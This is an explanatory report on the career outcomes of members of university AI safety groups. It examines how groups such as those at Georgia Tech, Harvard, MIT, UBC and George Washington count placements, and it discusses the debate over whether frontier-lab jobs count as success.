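# Career outcomes of members of student AI safety groups

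## What student AI safety groups do and where their members go next

Student AI safety groups are campus clubs concerned with the risks from advanced AI. They teach students how AI systems might cause serious harm, through misuse or by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, and what researchers and governments are trying to do about it. Some members later work on these risks professionally, but no group or funder appears to have published a complete count of them.

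Groups usually bring newcomers in through an "intro fellowship", a reading and discussion course that lasts six to ten weeks. The name can suggest a job or a paid research post to outsiders, but participants are unpaid, though groups usually provide dinner.

### One student's path

The steps below follow a hypothetical second-year computer science student at MIT, starting in September 2026. She knows some Python and has read about AI risk in the news. The programs and dates are real, but few students will take every step or take them in this order.

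Students at MIT can start with the intro fellowship run by MIT AI Alignment, the campus group. According to the group's *Get Involved*, about ten students meet weekly with two facilitators for eight weeks, with no homework. The spring 2026 curriculum in the group's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) covers forecasts of AI progress, technical approaches to safety, policy, careers in the field, and problems such as "outer alignment", the gap between the goal developers intend and the goal they actually specify for the system. At the University of California, Irvine, AI Safety UCI tells applicants that its eight-week course should be "your first step in exploring a career in technical AI safety research".

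Our student likes the course and wants to do more. She applies for membership, which takes about an hour and requires the intro fellowship or equivalent experience. Members of the MIT group get round-the-clock access to an office, computing power for experiments, weekly discussions of new research, and technical courses with hired teaching assistants. Between semesters she can attend a bootcamp that the group runs with a local nonprofit, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. It asks for Python and introductory linear algebra and aims to get people to the point where they can reproduce published machine-learning papers in code. (Independent researchers and students from other Boston-area universities can join as well, so a "member" of this student group is not always an MIT student, or a student at all.)

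The AI Safety Student Team at Harvard runs an eight-week policy reading group each semester for students more interested in government. The spring 2026 group, called the *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*, discussed questions such as how well US export controls on computing power have worked so far. Students could take it alongside the technical course.

A member's next step is a first research project, which she probably has to find off campus. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs beginners with experienced mentors for three-month remote projects that take five to twenty hours a week. It admits undergraduates, graduate students and working professionals, and does not require research experience. Student groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford organized its early rounds, and Kairos, a nonprofit that funds and advises many student groups, took it over in 2024.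 SPAR has become hard to get into. Kairos (2026) reports 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months before, and expects to accept well over 500 people, so perhaps one application in ten or twelve succeeds. Some student groups run small projects for students who are too junior to get a place.

After SPAR she might try for a more selective training program, meaning a program outside the group that prepares people for safety or policy work. Two of the best known are these:

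- MATS offers twelve weeks of mentored research, based mainly in Berkeley and London, with housing, meals and a stipend of $6,400 a month. MATS looks for technical people who show research promise, even without machine-learning experience, and for policy professionals who can engage with the technology.
- ERA offers ten weeks of full-time mentored research in Cambridge, England, on technical safety, governance, or the ground between them. ERA takes people at any career stage, and the stipend that ERA advertises for its winter 2027 round is £10,000.

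The Horizon Fellowship is the closest equivalent for policy work in Washington. It pays people to work on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Applicants don't need policy experience, and according to Rutgers's listing, students who graduate by summer 2027 can join the 2027 cohort if they are eligible to work in the United States. Junior fellows, typically people with less than three years of full-time work and no PhD, can go only to think tanks, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Their fellowships last six months, with a base salary of $78,000.

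The Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association's *Getting into AI law and policy* directs law students first to the Harvard group's intro fellowship and then to a list of more than a dozen programs, including SPAR, ERA, MATS and Horizon.

MIT AI Alignment says its members and alumni have gone on to work at OpenAI, Anthropic, the nonprofits METR, Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The group does not say how many have done so or what work they do there.

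### Four destinations, one of them a waypoint

Members who stay in the field mostly go into training programs, safety research, frontier labs or policy jobs. Safety research is work intended to make AI systems safer, whether at a nonprofit such as Redwood Research, at a university or elsewhere. Frontier labs are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable models. Policy jobs are in government agencies, legislatures, think tanks and advocacy organizations.

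The categories overlap because "frontier lab" describes an employer and "safety research" describes the work. Someone who studies model safety at Anthropic belongs in both. A colleague may instead do capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, and a record that lists only the employer doesn't show which work each person does. Similarly, a Horizon fellow may spend the placement year on biotechnology rather than AI.

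A place in a training program is an intermediate step, though it is easy to mistake for a career outcome. A student could do SPAR in her second year, ERA in her third and MATS after graduation, and so account for three acceptances without yet having a job. MATS also funds extensions of six to twelve months, and more than 80 percent of the fellows who apply for one get it, so a person can spend well over a year in a single program. Other people apply repeatedly before they get in, and MATS encourages them to reapply.

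### Why supporters expect large effects

The case for student groups rests mostly on timing. *AI Safety University Groups*, an early essay in favor of the groups, points out that students have not settled on a career and that most of them, even among those interested in AI, have never heard of AI safety. If a few evenings of discussion can redirect someone with forty years of work ahead, an organizer's time could have a very large effect. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, similarly argues that one hour spent bringing people into the field may enable many hours of direct work.

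A founder of the group at the University of British Columbia held an optimistic version of this view. The founder believed that students think so little about their careers that hearing strong arguments about AI risk would be enough to turn many of them toward safety work. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* reports that this hope was one reason the club was started, but that the group's own survey of its course participants later gave it little support.

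Funders have paid for a good deal of growth. *AI Safety University Groups* counted only 16 AI safety groups when effective altruism, the movement many of them came from, had more than 80 university groups worldwide. By 2026, Pathfinder, Kairos's program to support students who run groups, had grown from 15 organizers a semester to over 100. A copy of Kairos's home page lists 65 organizers at 51 universities in 11 countries for fall 2025. These figures count organizers rather than groups, and one group can have several. They also leave out groups that take no money or mentoring from Pathfinder.

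In July 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the main philanthropic funder of this work, handed the funding of most university AI safety groups to Kairos (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*). Open Philanthropy said it still considered the groups extremely impactful but that organizers needed more active support than it had been able to give.

Some of the rise from 15 to over 100 probably reflects a change of funder rather than new activity on campus. Before the handover, Kairos's program for organizers mainly provided mentoring; afterwards, it also took in groups that would previously have applied to Open Philanthropy for money. A new group in the program gets $500 to start with, later funding based on a budget, and regular calls with an experienced organizer.

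In July 2026, 37 of the top 100 US universities had an AI safety group, according to *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026). Chin and Rodskog's project, which Kairos funds, looks for students who might start groups at the other 63.

### Why results come late

The second-year student's intro fellowship starts in the week of September 28, 2026, after the deadlines for the next rounds of Horizon (August 30), MATS (September 6) and ERA (September 13). If SPAR keeps to last year's calendar, she can apply in January and begin in February. The next MATS and ERA rounds both run from January into spring, during the US semester, so an undergraduate who got a place would have to take leave or wait for a round at another time of year. Horizon takes nearly a year from application to first day of work. On a four-year degree she graduates in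 2029, so she will still be a student if her group checks on its 2026 intake a year later.

How soon members start jobs in the field depends on whom the group recruits. A master's student or a final-year PhD student can start within months, and *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* advises organizers who expect very powerful AI soon to favor graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years. A group that follows this advice will have career outcomes to report sooner than one that teaches first-years, regardless of how well it teaches.

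Supporters have recently argued that undergraduates, too, are moving into AI safety work faster. Chin and Rodskog write that it is "not uncommon" for top talent to go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to twelve months. Kairos used to estimate that the most promising people in its programs took one to three years to have an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. It attributes the change mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, which has led some students to drop out of university for direct work. Both claims are limited to the strongest candidates. Kairos's estimate covers roughly the top 30 percent of Pathfinder participants and the top 10 percent of SPAR participants, by its own assessment, and it says that it is hard to be precise about who belongs in these groups. The figures are little guide to how long ordinary members take to reach that point, or whether they reach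 it at all.

### Where members went, and what the group had to do with it

Suppose that in 2029 our student takes a research job at Redwood Research. Her job is then a matter of record, and anyone who knows her name can find it with some searching.

It is much harder to say whether MIT AI Alignment changed where she went. That depends on what she would have done had the group not existed, and a student who signs up for eight weeks of discussion about AI risk may already have been heading into the field. Kairos has the same difficulty with the around 80 people it counts as having taken full-time safety or policy roles after its programs. It believes it was mostly responsible for a large fraction of those careers, but acknowledges that this is harder to establish than the jobs themselves.

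A group could redirect many careers without making AI any safer. In the comments on the Kairos announcement, one reader asked how the organization would ensure that the people it trains do not simply help AI companies move faster. A university group organizer replied that the safety field is so much smaller that accidentally training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be worth it. The first reader then asked whether training one of each would slow AI progress or speed it up if progress at its present speed requires nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. Neither offered data. A list of placements would not settle the question, because the answer depends on whether safety work at these companies slows AI development or enables it.

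## What counts as a career outcome and how groups count it

In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (2026), Georgia Tech's student group reported placing more than 15 members in "AI safety roles" since its previous update. Later in the post, the group describes these as "paid fellowships & full-time roles". The figure combines research programs that last a few months with permanent jobs, and the post doesn't include a separate count for each.

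An organizer elsewhere who wanted to compare her own group with Georgia Tech's would also need to know whom Georgia Tech's group considers a member, whether it counts internships or part-time projects, when the count took place, and whether it would include someone who took a safety job and quit after six months. Groups rarely publish these details, and each one can change the result a great deal.

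### Who is in the denominator

When student groups calculate the rate of a career outcome, they can use participants, engaged members, or organizers as the denominator. Participants have taken at least one program, usually the intro fellowship. Engaged members have stayed active afterwards, and organizers help run the group. These sets differ greatly in size. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* (Yixiong and Parv, 2025) estimates that fewer than 20 percent of people who take Georgia Tech's intro fellowship become engaged members, though more than 90 percent of the organizers and engaged members came through it.

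In an invented example, 160 people apply to a group's intro fellowship over a few years, and 110 take part. Twenty participants become engaged members, and 8 of those 20 run the group. Later, 5 of the 20 have AI safety jobs, and 4 of those 5 were organizers.

| Denominator (invented figures) | People in safety jobs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 160 applicants | 5 | 3% |
| 110 participants | 5 | 5% |
| 20 engaged members | 5 | 25% |
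| 8 organizers | 4 | 50% |

All four rates are correct. The 5 percent is the most relevant rate for a student deciding whether to sign up for the course, since she doesn't yet know whether she will stay. The 50 percent describes people who cared enough to run a club about AI risk, and many of them might have looked for such jobs anyway. The applicant rate is the least useful because it depends on advertising. If more posters drew another 160 applicants with little interest in the subject, the rate would halve without any change in anyone's career.

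Membership rules also affect the rate. At a workshop of about 15 organizers, everyone agreed that groups should be selective about membership and remove inactive members. That may be a good way to run a club, but it also takes the people least likely to enter the field out of the denominator. If the invented group removed 8 inactive people from its list of 20 and none of them had a safety job, its rate would rise from 25 to 42 percent.

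These counts include some non-students, such as the approximately 27 accepted to Georgia Tech's 2025–26 intro fellowships. If a working engineer takes the course and moves to a safety job a year later, the group can reasonably count him as a participant, but his move is weak evidence of what happens to undergraduates. Someone who applies in both the fall and the spring may also appear twice among the applicants unless the group removes duplicates.

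### Which positions qualify, and on what date

Georgia Tech's list of placements includes part-time SPAR projects, MATS, ERA, the Horizon Fellowship, Meta's alignment team and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. It also includes grants, which are not positions. Kairos uses a much stricter definition, and its total of around 80 counts only people in full-time roles at organizations it considers committed to AI safety or policy. Because the criteria differ so much, the two totals can't be compared, even roughly.

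Each rule is defensible. An undergraduate group that followed Kairos's rule might have nothing to report on most of its members until long after its organizers had graduated. A group that counts every training place will have something to report each semester, but it may be counting the same few people repeatedly as they move between programs.

Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, writes in the 2026 post *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that Adam Kaufman joined the Harvard group's reading group, did MATS at Redwood Research, took time off from university and has worked at Redwood ever since. A tally of the Harvard group's placements would count him twice, once for MATS and once for Redwood, while a tally of people would count him once.

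It is also hard to decide how to count work that isn't research. One of Georgia Tech's organizers did the Astra Fellowship, a program in Berkeley, and is now chief of staff at METR. A count of researchers alone would leave him out, although Kairos argues that the field is now shorter of generalists than of researchers. Some of these generalists will work for organizations like Kairos that bring more people into the field, so a group could have an excellent placement rate and still produce few people who study AI systems or write policy. Bergal thinks that many recent hires at large safety organizations could do more good by recruiting and training others, but readers should still be able to see how many of a group's placements are in recruiting and training.

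Neither rule fits PhD students well. A student who begins a doctorate on AI safety has committed four or five years to the subject, longer than most fellowships last, but a funder may not count the doctorate as a "full-time role".

Whether a group counts everyone who ever took a safety job or only those who hold one now can matter as much as which positions it counts. Only the second count falls when people leave. Kairos searched for people now working in the field, so its figure should exclude most of those who have left. If one of the five people in the invented group quit after eight months, the group could report that 25 percent of its engaged members had entered the field or that 20 percent were working in it.

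Older intakes have also had more time to reach a career outcome. A group that adds up everyone since 2022 mixes people who graduated years ago with people who finished the intro fellowship last month. A rapidly growing group has a larger share of recent members, so it will look worse than a stable one even if its members do equally well over time. The simplest remedy is to check each intake at the same points, perhaps two and four years after the course, and to report the intakes separately.

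### How groups find out

The easiest method is to ask the organizers what they remember. They will know where their friends went, and they can often say what someone does at work as well as who employs them. But they are most likely to remember other organizers. In the invented group, they would recall four of the five people with safety jobs and might forget the fifth. They would know very little about the 90 participants who drifted away, one of whom could have entered the field by another route without telling anyone. Organizers also graduate, so Yixiong and Parv urge groups to write handover documents, though mainly to pass on how to run events and keep contacts rather than how to track alumni.

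Through an alumni survey, a group can reach people whom the organizers have forgotten and ask them about the work itself. But people who entered the field have more reason to reply. Suppose the invented group wrote to all 110 participants and 40 answered, including all 5 with safety jobs. The rate among those who replied would be 12.5 percent, while the true rate would be about 5 percent. The group could make the result less misleading by reporting how many people didn't answer and giving the lowest rate consistent with the replies, which here would be 5 out of 110. Respondents also decide for themselves whether they "work on AI safety", so two people with the same job may answer differently.

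For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former participants in nine training programs, including MATS and ERA. His data include only people who listed the program on their profile, and he expects that people are much less likely to list junior programs than prestigious ones. When a reader asked how he had decided who was working in AI safety, he answered that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He describes his estimate that around 80 percent of alumni still work in the field as directional.

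A student group that searched LinkedIn for its own name would have a harder time finding participants than Clay did. An eight-week discussion course is more junior than any of the programs he studied, so many participants will leave it off their profiles, while organizers will usually list their leadership positions. The search would again find mostly organizers. It is better to start from the group's attendance records and look up each person, although this takes longer and some people will have common names or no profile.

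Profiles are also often vague about the work. Kaufman is a "member of technical staff" at Redwood. Gabriel Wu, a former director of the Harvard group, has the same title at OpenAI, where he works on alignment. From his title and employer alone, someone searching LinkedIn couldn't tell whether Wu was making models safer or more powerful.

Many groups show employers' logos instead of publishing a count. The home page of Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) has one set of logos for organizations that members "have worked with" and another for those where members have gone on to full-time employment. It gives no headcounts, dates or roles. A logo might represent one person or ten, and it can stay on the page after they have changed jobs, though a note warns that the logos don't imply current affiliation or endorsement. Groups also have more reason to display a well-known company than a state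 legislator's office. The logos are probably meant to show first-year students which employers members have reached, but nobody can calculate a rate from them.

The Harvard group, AISST, has also counted papers. In its review of summer 2024, it reported that members had pursued and released over 24 technical papers and governance works since June 1, many of them led or substantially written by undergraduates. This count is a good measure of members' participation in research but not of their careers, since one member can write three papers and then go into finance, and four members can share one paper and all stay in the field.

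Kairos is testing a database called Talent Commons, in which several organizations would pool information about program participants and job applicants who consent. The main aim is to help employers find candidates, but Kairos hopes the database could also be used to track what programs achieve. It would still have gaps because people will be able to opt out, and those who no longer want a job in AI safety have the least reason to stay in it.

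### Whether a job at a frontier lab is a success

People disagree about which jobs are worth having, most sharply about jobs at the frontier labs, and better records wouldn't resolve this. Groups and their funders usually count safety jobs at these labs. Georgia Tech lists Meta's alignment team and Anthropic's fellows program among its placements without comment. According to Bergal, Coefficient Giving included AI lab employees in its survey of people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, impactful work on catastrophic risks.

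The case for counting these jobs rests largely on access. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, says that people can design a company's safety processes better if they work with the systems and staff concerned. It considers some of these roles "probably among the highest-impact jobs out there" and argues that a frontier company could be a strong force for good, but it calls the impact of working at a lab hard to assess. Part of its case is that some of the roles are very hard to fill, because they need a lot of skill and sometimes many years of experience. That argument applies less to new graduates, the people a student group is most likely to be counting.

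Critics argue that safety staff at AI labs cannot keep their work separate from the labs' main business. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that the labs mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, that none of them is on track to solve the hard problems of alignment, and that people who plan to do only safety work there misunderstand the labs' incentives. On this view, a placement at Anthropic or OpenAI should count against a group.

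An older post, *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, gives more detail on how safety work might do harm. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models can also help companies turn them into products. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent some accidents and also make the model easier to sell. The post adds that research on dangerous capabilities inside a lab can give colleagues ideas for building those capabilities.

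The exchange under Kairos's 2026 funding announcement was about the same worry. The university organizer who defended Kairos said that it screens applicants for people who really care about making AI go well and helps them think about questions such as whether to take safety jobs at the labs at all. The reader who had raised the objection was not satisfied, wanted a robust program to encourage people to leave when they come to think they are making things worse, and doubted that the field had a good record of doing this. Such a program's successes would look like failures in most placement counts, because someone who resigned from a lab on principle would disappear from the list of people in safety jobs.

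A commenter on Bergal's post imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program that sends 500 more people to each side. The safety field would grow by 50 percent and the capabilities field by only 5 percent, so the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter considered this a clear improvement, even though half of the trainees had gone to the "wrong" side.

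The objector under the Kairos post used almost the same ratio, nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, to suggest the opposite. Which conclusion follows depends on what safety researchers do. If they work against the risks that capabilities researchers create, the balance between the two matters, and adding equal numbers of both improves it. But if AI companies need a certain amount of safety work before they can build and release more powerful systems, a shortage of safety staff might hold them back, since high salaries already attract plenty of capabilities researchers. Each new safety researcher could then allow nine other people to get on with their work, and even a program that produced only safety researchers might speed up AI development.

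Commenters on Bergal's post cited figures on where MATS alumni work, ranging from 3 people in capabilities for every 100 in safety to 1 for every 8, but a person's job category doesn't show whether their work slows a company down. One commenter pointed out that people dispute the categories themselves. Safety work that is good enough to keep today's models usable, but fails on much more powerful ones, might count as capabilities work.

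The participants' guesses about relative value also differed widely. A commenter from MATS thought that one typical new safety researcher might make up for about 100 capabilities researchers, though 10 wouldn't be a crazy estimate. Another argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to get people to take AI risk seriously, and that if those companies count, such efforts have probably done more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who blames the efforts for the companies must also credit them with the wider movement concerned about catastrophic risks. She added that AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere that new programs can do little to accelerate it. Her second point is more relevant to a student group in 2026, which has no realistic prospect of giving rise to another company like OpenAI, though one of its members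 may well become an engineer at OpenAI itself.

In an older forum discussion of university groups, one participant guessed that the groups contribute about one unit of capabilities research for every 20 of safety research, with a plausible range from 1:10 to 1:50, but added that the numbers weren't very trustworthy. They reasoned that students who join are generally interested in AI already, so the groups create few new AI researchers. Another participant said they would be surprised if the ratio were as low as 1:20, or even 1:10. Neither had a count to support their view, and one of them noted that data would be hard to collect because most of the effects come years after a student joins.

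Some members seem to end up in capabilities work without intending to. Participants in the same discussion knew of people who couldn't find safety jobs, or didn't want the ones available, and went into capabilities instead. They also knew of recent graduates who were applying for both. In 2023, MATS acknowledged criticisms that training programs produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs and that some of those people end up advancing capabilities. So a group could teach the same course two years running and send more people into capabilities work in the second year because safety organizations were hiring less.

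Groups can report lab jobs on a separate line, with the company and the kind of work, without first settling the argument. When a reader asked Clay for this breakdown, he replied that about 4.5 percent of the people in his data, or around 30, were at frontier labs but not explicitly on safety teams. Supporters of lab safety work would worry mainly about those 30, while critics who also object to the safety teams would want the number of people on those teams added. The label "safety team" may also be too broad, since technical safety research and production implementation are distinct roles at frontier companies, as *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* notes.

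### Why policy jobs are harder to classify and to find

Redwood Research is easy to recognize as a safety organization, but Georgia Tech's placements also include the Georgia House of Representatives and the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which both cover many subjects besides AI. A list of approved employers doesn't help much in classifying these jobs. Whoever counts them has to find out what each person works on, and that can change. A legislative aide may spend one month on an AI bill and the next on school funding.

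People in policy also move between kinds of employer. According to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, an alumna named Claire went on to work with the United Nations and the US government, became a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. She has worked on related questions throughout, but a count by employer would put her in government, at a research institute or at a technology company, depending on the year. Whether the Microsoft job counts as a safety outcome depends on one's position in the dispute over labs and on whether she is shaping the company's conduct or representing its interests to governments, which her job title doesn't show.

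Alumni in policy jobs are also harder to find. Researchers put their names on papers, and technical staff at safety nonprofits often appear on the organization's website. A junior employee in a government office may leave no public trace of her work, and many early-career policy jobs last only a few months. Someone on a fellowship may list either the program that pays her or the office that hosts her, so a search for one name alone will miss some people. Groups that depend on searches therefore tend to undercount their policy alumni. Counting every job in a public office as AI policy will produce an overcount.

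Some political work doesn't involve a job. Kairos reports that more people have been canvassing for candidates who care about AI safety. Yixiong and Parv write that about a dozen members of the Georgia Tech group spent roughly three weeks writing responses to two federal requests for comment on AI strategy, and that the group showed congressional staff how to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. These activities could matter more than another think-tank internship, but a count of placements would not include them.

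### Leaving university early

Kairos sees students dropping out as a sign of urgency, and also as one of the "highly risky" moves that people now make to get into AI safety. In a comment on Yixiong and Parv's post, a University of Chicago organizer wrote that three students there had dropped out, but did not say what they did next. The organizer added that the students most serious about having an impact before very powerful AI arrives tend to drop out.

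A placement count records a student who leaves university for a safety job as an early success, but it omits the risks to the student. She may lose a scholarship or, if she is studying abroad, her visa. Without a degree, she will find it harder to start a PhD or get some government jobs, two of the routes that student groups recommend. Her first position may not last, either. A student who left university for MATS could be without a job, a program or a degree a little over a year later, even with an extension.

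Taking a semester off is a much smaller risk than dropping out, largely because the student can go back. Max Nadeau took a semester off as a Harvard undergraduate to intern at Redwood, then graduated, and now works on technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving. His story and Kaufman's both come from Bergal, who says she partly cherry-picked her examples from people she thinks are doing high-impact work, so they can't show how often such a break goes well. Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, left because she feared that AI might kill her before she could graduate. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* reports that she is now a technical writer at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and has no plans to return.

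The argument from urgency also influences students with weaker prospects. The undergraduate in *How do I plan my life* was due to graduate in 2028 and was seriously considering dropping out, partly because a PhD would take until 2031 at the earliest. They wanted to help with AI safety but doubted they had the potential to be a brilliant researcher. Kairos's estimate of how quickly its most promising participants enter the field may not apply to this student.

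Students who leave university early for a job may lose little if very powerful AI arrives before 2028, but if it takes another fifteen years, they will live with the decision throughout that time. The group that encouraged them to leave will have gained its placements two years early. Groups could at least count these students separately, distinguish a leave of absence from a permanent departure, and check a year later whether each student still has a job or has gone back to university.

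## What individual groups report about their members

Few student groups appear to have published both how many people they taught and how many of those people later found work in AI safety. The founders of the University of British Columbia group published both numbers. They had also written down their goals before they began, so their account is the easiest to judge.

### British Columbia: about seven people after one year

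Lucy and Josh, two final-year undergraduates, launched UBC AI Safety in autumn 2024. They hoped to get one to three students really excited about AI safety in the first year. Within two years, they wanted at least four people to be working on AI safety because the group existed, and at least 15 to take the idea more seriously.

*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes a group that drew far more students than its organizers had planned for. In the first term, 58 people applied for the intro fellowship and 32 got places. The second term drew 26 applications, enough for two discussion groups. A separate seven-week course of programming exercises for safety research had 26 applicants and 15 places. Altogether, about 50 people took part in a program, and over 150 joined the group's Slack workspace.

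The founders know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety. Several others were applying for entry-level jobs, internships and training. Seven out of 50 is 14 percent, which would be remarkable for such a young group, but 50 may be the wrong denominator. Lucy met a man at a dance class who already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience. He came to the group's events and later got into MATS and Anthropic's fellowship. If the seven include people like him, who may never have taken a course, the right denominator is everyone who attended any course or event. The founders don't give that total, but if it were 150, the rate would be under 5 percent. They also concede in a footnote that their goals did not define what counts as working on AI safety.

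Josh had expected more members to be pursuing safety careers. He was disappointed because the seven were few compared with the number of people who had shown up, and because the group's survey of course participants found only a small change in career plans. But the group may have met the target he and Lucy wrote down. If four of the seven owe their jobs to the group, it reached its two-year goal in about one year.

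Many participants were also reluctant to do more than attend. When the organizers offered an optional project over the mid-term break, a few people expressed interest but nobody did one. Two people came to a one-day project event. Only one first-term participant wanted to lead a discussion group in the second term. The organizers had not heard of anyone from the programming course getting into a training program. Some of this was because they had held the project day in the week before final exams and without mentors.

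Josh attributes his group's placement record largely to its location in Vancouver. The university has few faculty interested in AI safety, and he knows of no significant safety organization in Western Canada. Unlike the Harvard and Berkeley groups, his group has no well-known alumni to point to. Paid positions are also scarce and competitive everywhere, and some students have families or debts that rule out an uncertain career. If he is right, a group's placement record depends partly on where its university is, and a club in Vancouver could teach as well as one in Boston and still place fewer people.

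### Georgia Tech: placements in an "outlier year"

Georgia Tech's organizers have written accounts of two academic years, and only the second includes placements. Yixiong and Parv report that in 2024–25 more than 160 people applied for the intro fellowship, and the group ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students, or 96 to 128 places. Fewer than 20 percent of participants became engaged members, so there would have been at most about 25 that year.

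Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative received 359 applications for its technical and policy courses in 2025–26 and accepted about 169. The group reports that 70 of those accepted were undergraduates, 72 were graduate students and 27 were not students. The technical course had 126 of the places, about as many as the whole program had offered the year before.

The group measures retention by comparing each cohort's size at the end with its size at the start. The technical cohorts kept about half their people and the policy cohorts about 85 percent. At those rates, roughly 100 people would have finished if everyone accepted had turned up in the first week. The organizers now want to give priority to in-person courses because they find it easier to keep people engaged in the same room. Their numbers don't obviously support this, since the policy course lost far fewer people than the technical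 course even though a larger share of its places were online (27 of 43). But the fall policy course also turned away three out of four applicants, so its participants may have been keener from the start.

Georgia Tech's group estimates that it has between 50 and 100 active members, so its 15 or more placements, counting both fellowships and jobs, equal roughly 15 to 30 percent of active members, or about 9 percent of the year's intake. Neither percentage is a proper placement rate, because some of the people placed probably joined in earlier years. The organizers also call 2025–26 an "outlier year". Multiplying Georgia Tech's 15 placements by the number of student groups would probably overestimate their total output, because the figure comes from one of the best years at one of the larger clubs.

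Georgia Tech's group is also rare in having published participants' plans one year and some information about what happened to them the next. In late March 2025 it started "upskilling groups", in which people worked through a research-engineering curriculum and held each other accountable. Eight people had joined by the time of the first report, and most of them planned to become full-time safety researchers after graduating. About 40 people eventually took part. In July 2026 the organizers wrote that only two of them still worked with the group. They shut the program down because they had concluded that a demanding curriculum needs more contact than they had offered. The other 38 may include people who took safety jobs after graduating, but the organizers don't mention any.

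The group's internal research projects were only slightly more successful. The organizers sorted people into teams, gave them ideas and mentored them. They expect two of the six projects to produce publishable work, both behind schedule. They then tried getting course graduates to pick SPAR mentors whose work interested them, propose follow-up ideas and spend a week or two on one of those ideas. Nobody continued independently afterwards. The organizers aren't sure this problem is worth solving, since people who work in the field will need initiative at some point.

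One group's organizers write that almost everyone in the group who has completed a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in the field, showed an interest in AI safety early on. Glenn, a member, already had research of his own when two organizers met with him to hear about it. They kept talking, and he is now on a MATS extension and starting an organization.

### Harvard and MIT: a large intake in 2022 and a productive summer in 2024

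The Harvard AI Safety Team (now AISST) and MIT AI Alignment published some of the earliest detailed figures, which cover autumn 2022. In three months they grew from about 15 students who read papers together once a week into two large organizations. More than 230 people applied for their joint intro fellowship, and about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly reading groups. About 60 of them (46 percent) were still attending late in the term.

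The MIT programs lost significantly more people than Harvard's, so Harvard's retention must have been better than the combined 46 percent. The organizers suggested that MIT lost more because it had no office, its programs started later, fewer friends joined together, and its students may dislike reading groups. The curriculum may also have led people to leave on both campuses. Many participants named recent research on the inner workings of neural networks as their favorite topic, but the course covered it only in weeks seven and eight, after many others had left.

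The two groups' policy courses kept 14 of their 15 participants. Georgia Tech had the same pattern three years later. The policy courses were much smaller than the technical ones. Students who seek out a course on AI policy may already know they want it, whereas a technical course attracts anyone curious about the technology.

Results from Harvard and MIT may not predict how groups elsewhere will do, because those two had resources that others may lack. Organizers at British Columbia, for example, struggled to find rooms. At Harvard and MIT, more than a dozen organizers each gave over ten hours a week, several of them working nearly full time, and nearly all the discussion leaders had done safety research. The groups paired 20 students with research mentors and ran two retreats for 85 people, with guests from Redwood Research, OpenAI and Anthropic.

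The 2022 update doesn't report career outcomes, and a single term was too soon to measure them. Now would be a good time to follow up, since most of the undergraduates among those 130 people will have graduated and someone presumably still has the list of names.

In a 2024 review, AISST reported over 24 papers and policy works from one summer. The review names 16 members as authors or contributors. Nine were Harvard undergraduates or had graduated that year, and most of the others were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Two members, one a postdoc and the other a former postdoc, contributed to nine of the works. Three of those nine are about MRI scans and have little to do with the risks the group was set up to address.

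The papers are better evidence of who belongs to AISST than of what an intro fellowship does for a second-year student. AISST says that many of its members arrive "equipped to contribute", while others learn through its courses and meetings. Its count of papers also leaves out most policy work. At least five members published work on governance that summer, and AISST says many more had governance roles that don't lead to publications, but it doesn't give a number.

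### George Washington: a policy group's first semester

In January 2026, an undergraduate in his final semester started the AI Policy Accelerator, George Washington University's first student group for AI policy. *Reflections on building an AI policy student group* (Robins, 2026) compares what happened with the targets he had privately written down beforehand.

Robins had wanted at least 20 active members. About 50 students came to at least one event, but only around a dozen came regularly. He had also wanted at least four members to get roles in technology policy or at think tanks. In an exit survey, three said they had, and three more had applied and were waiting to hear. Robins marks this goal a "probable success". The three who reported getting roles are about a quarter of the regular attendees, or about 6 percent of everyone who came to an event.

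Robins doesn't report how many people answered the survey, and he warns that those who tried the group and disliked it probably didn't answer. His question was also broader than AI safety. Most of the members' policy memos covered what he calls "mundane" topics, such as deepfakes and mental-health chatbots, and one argued for ending San Francisco's ban on using AI to set rents. A member who spends a summer on such issues has a technology policy role, but many supporters of AI safety groups wouldn't count it as AI safety work. Robins is confident that at least three members are now heading for AI safety or policy careers they would not otherwise have pursued, although he finds it hard to credit the group with any particular job.

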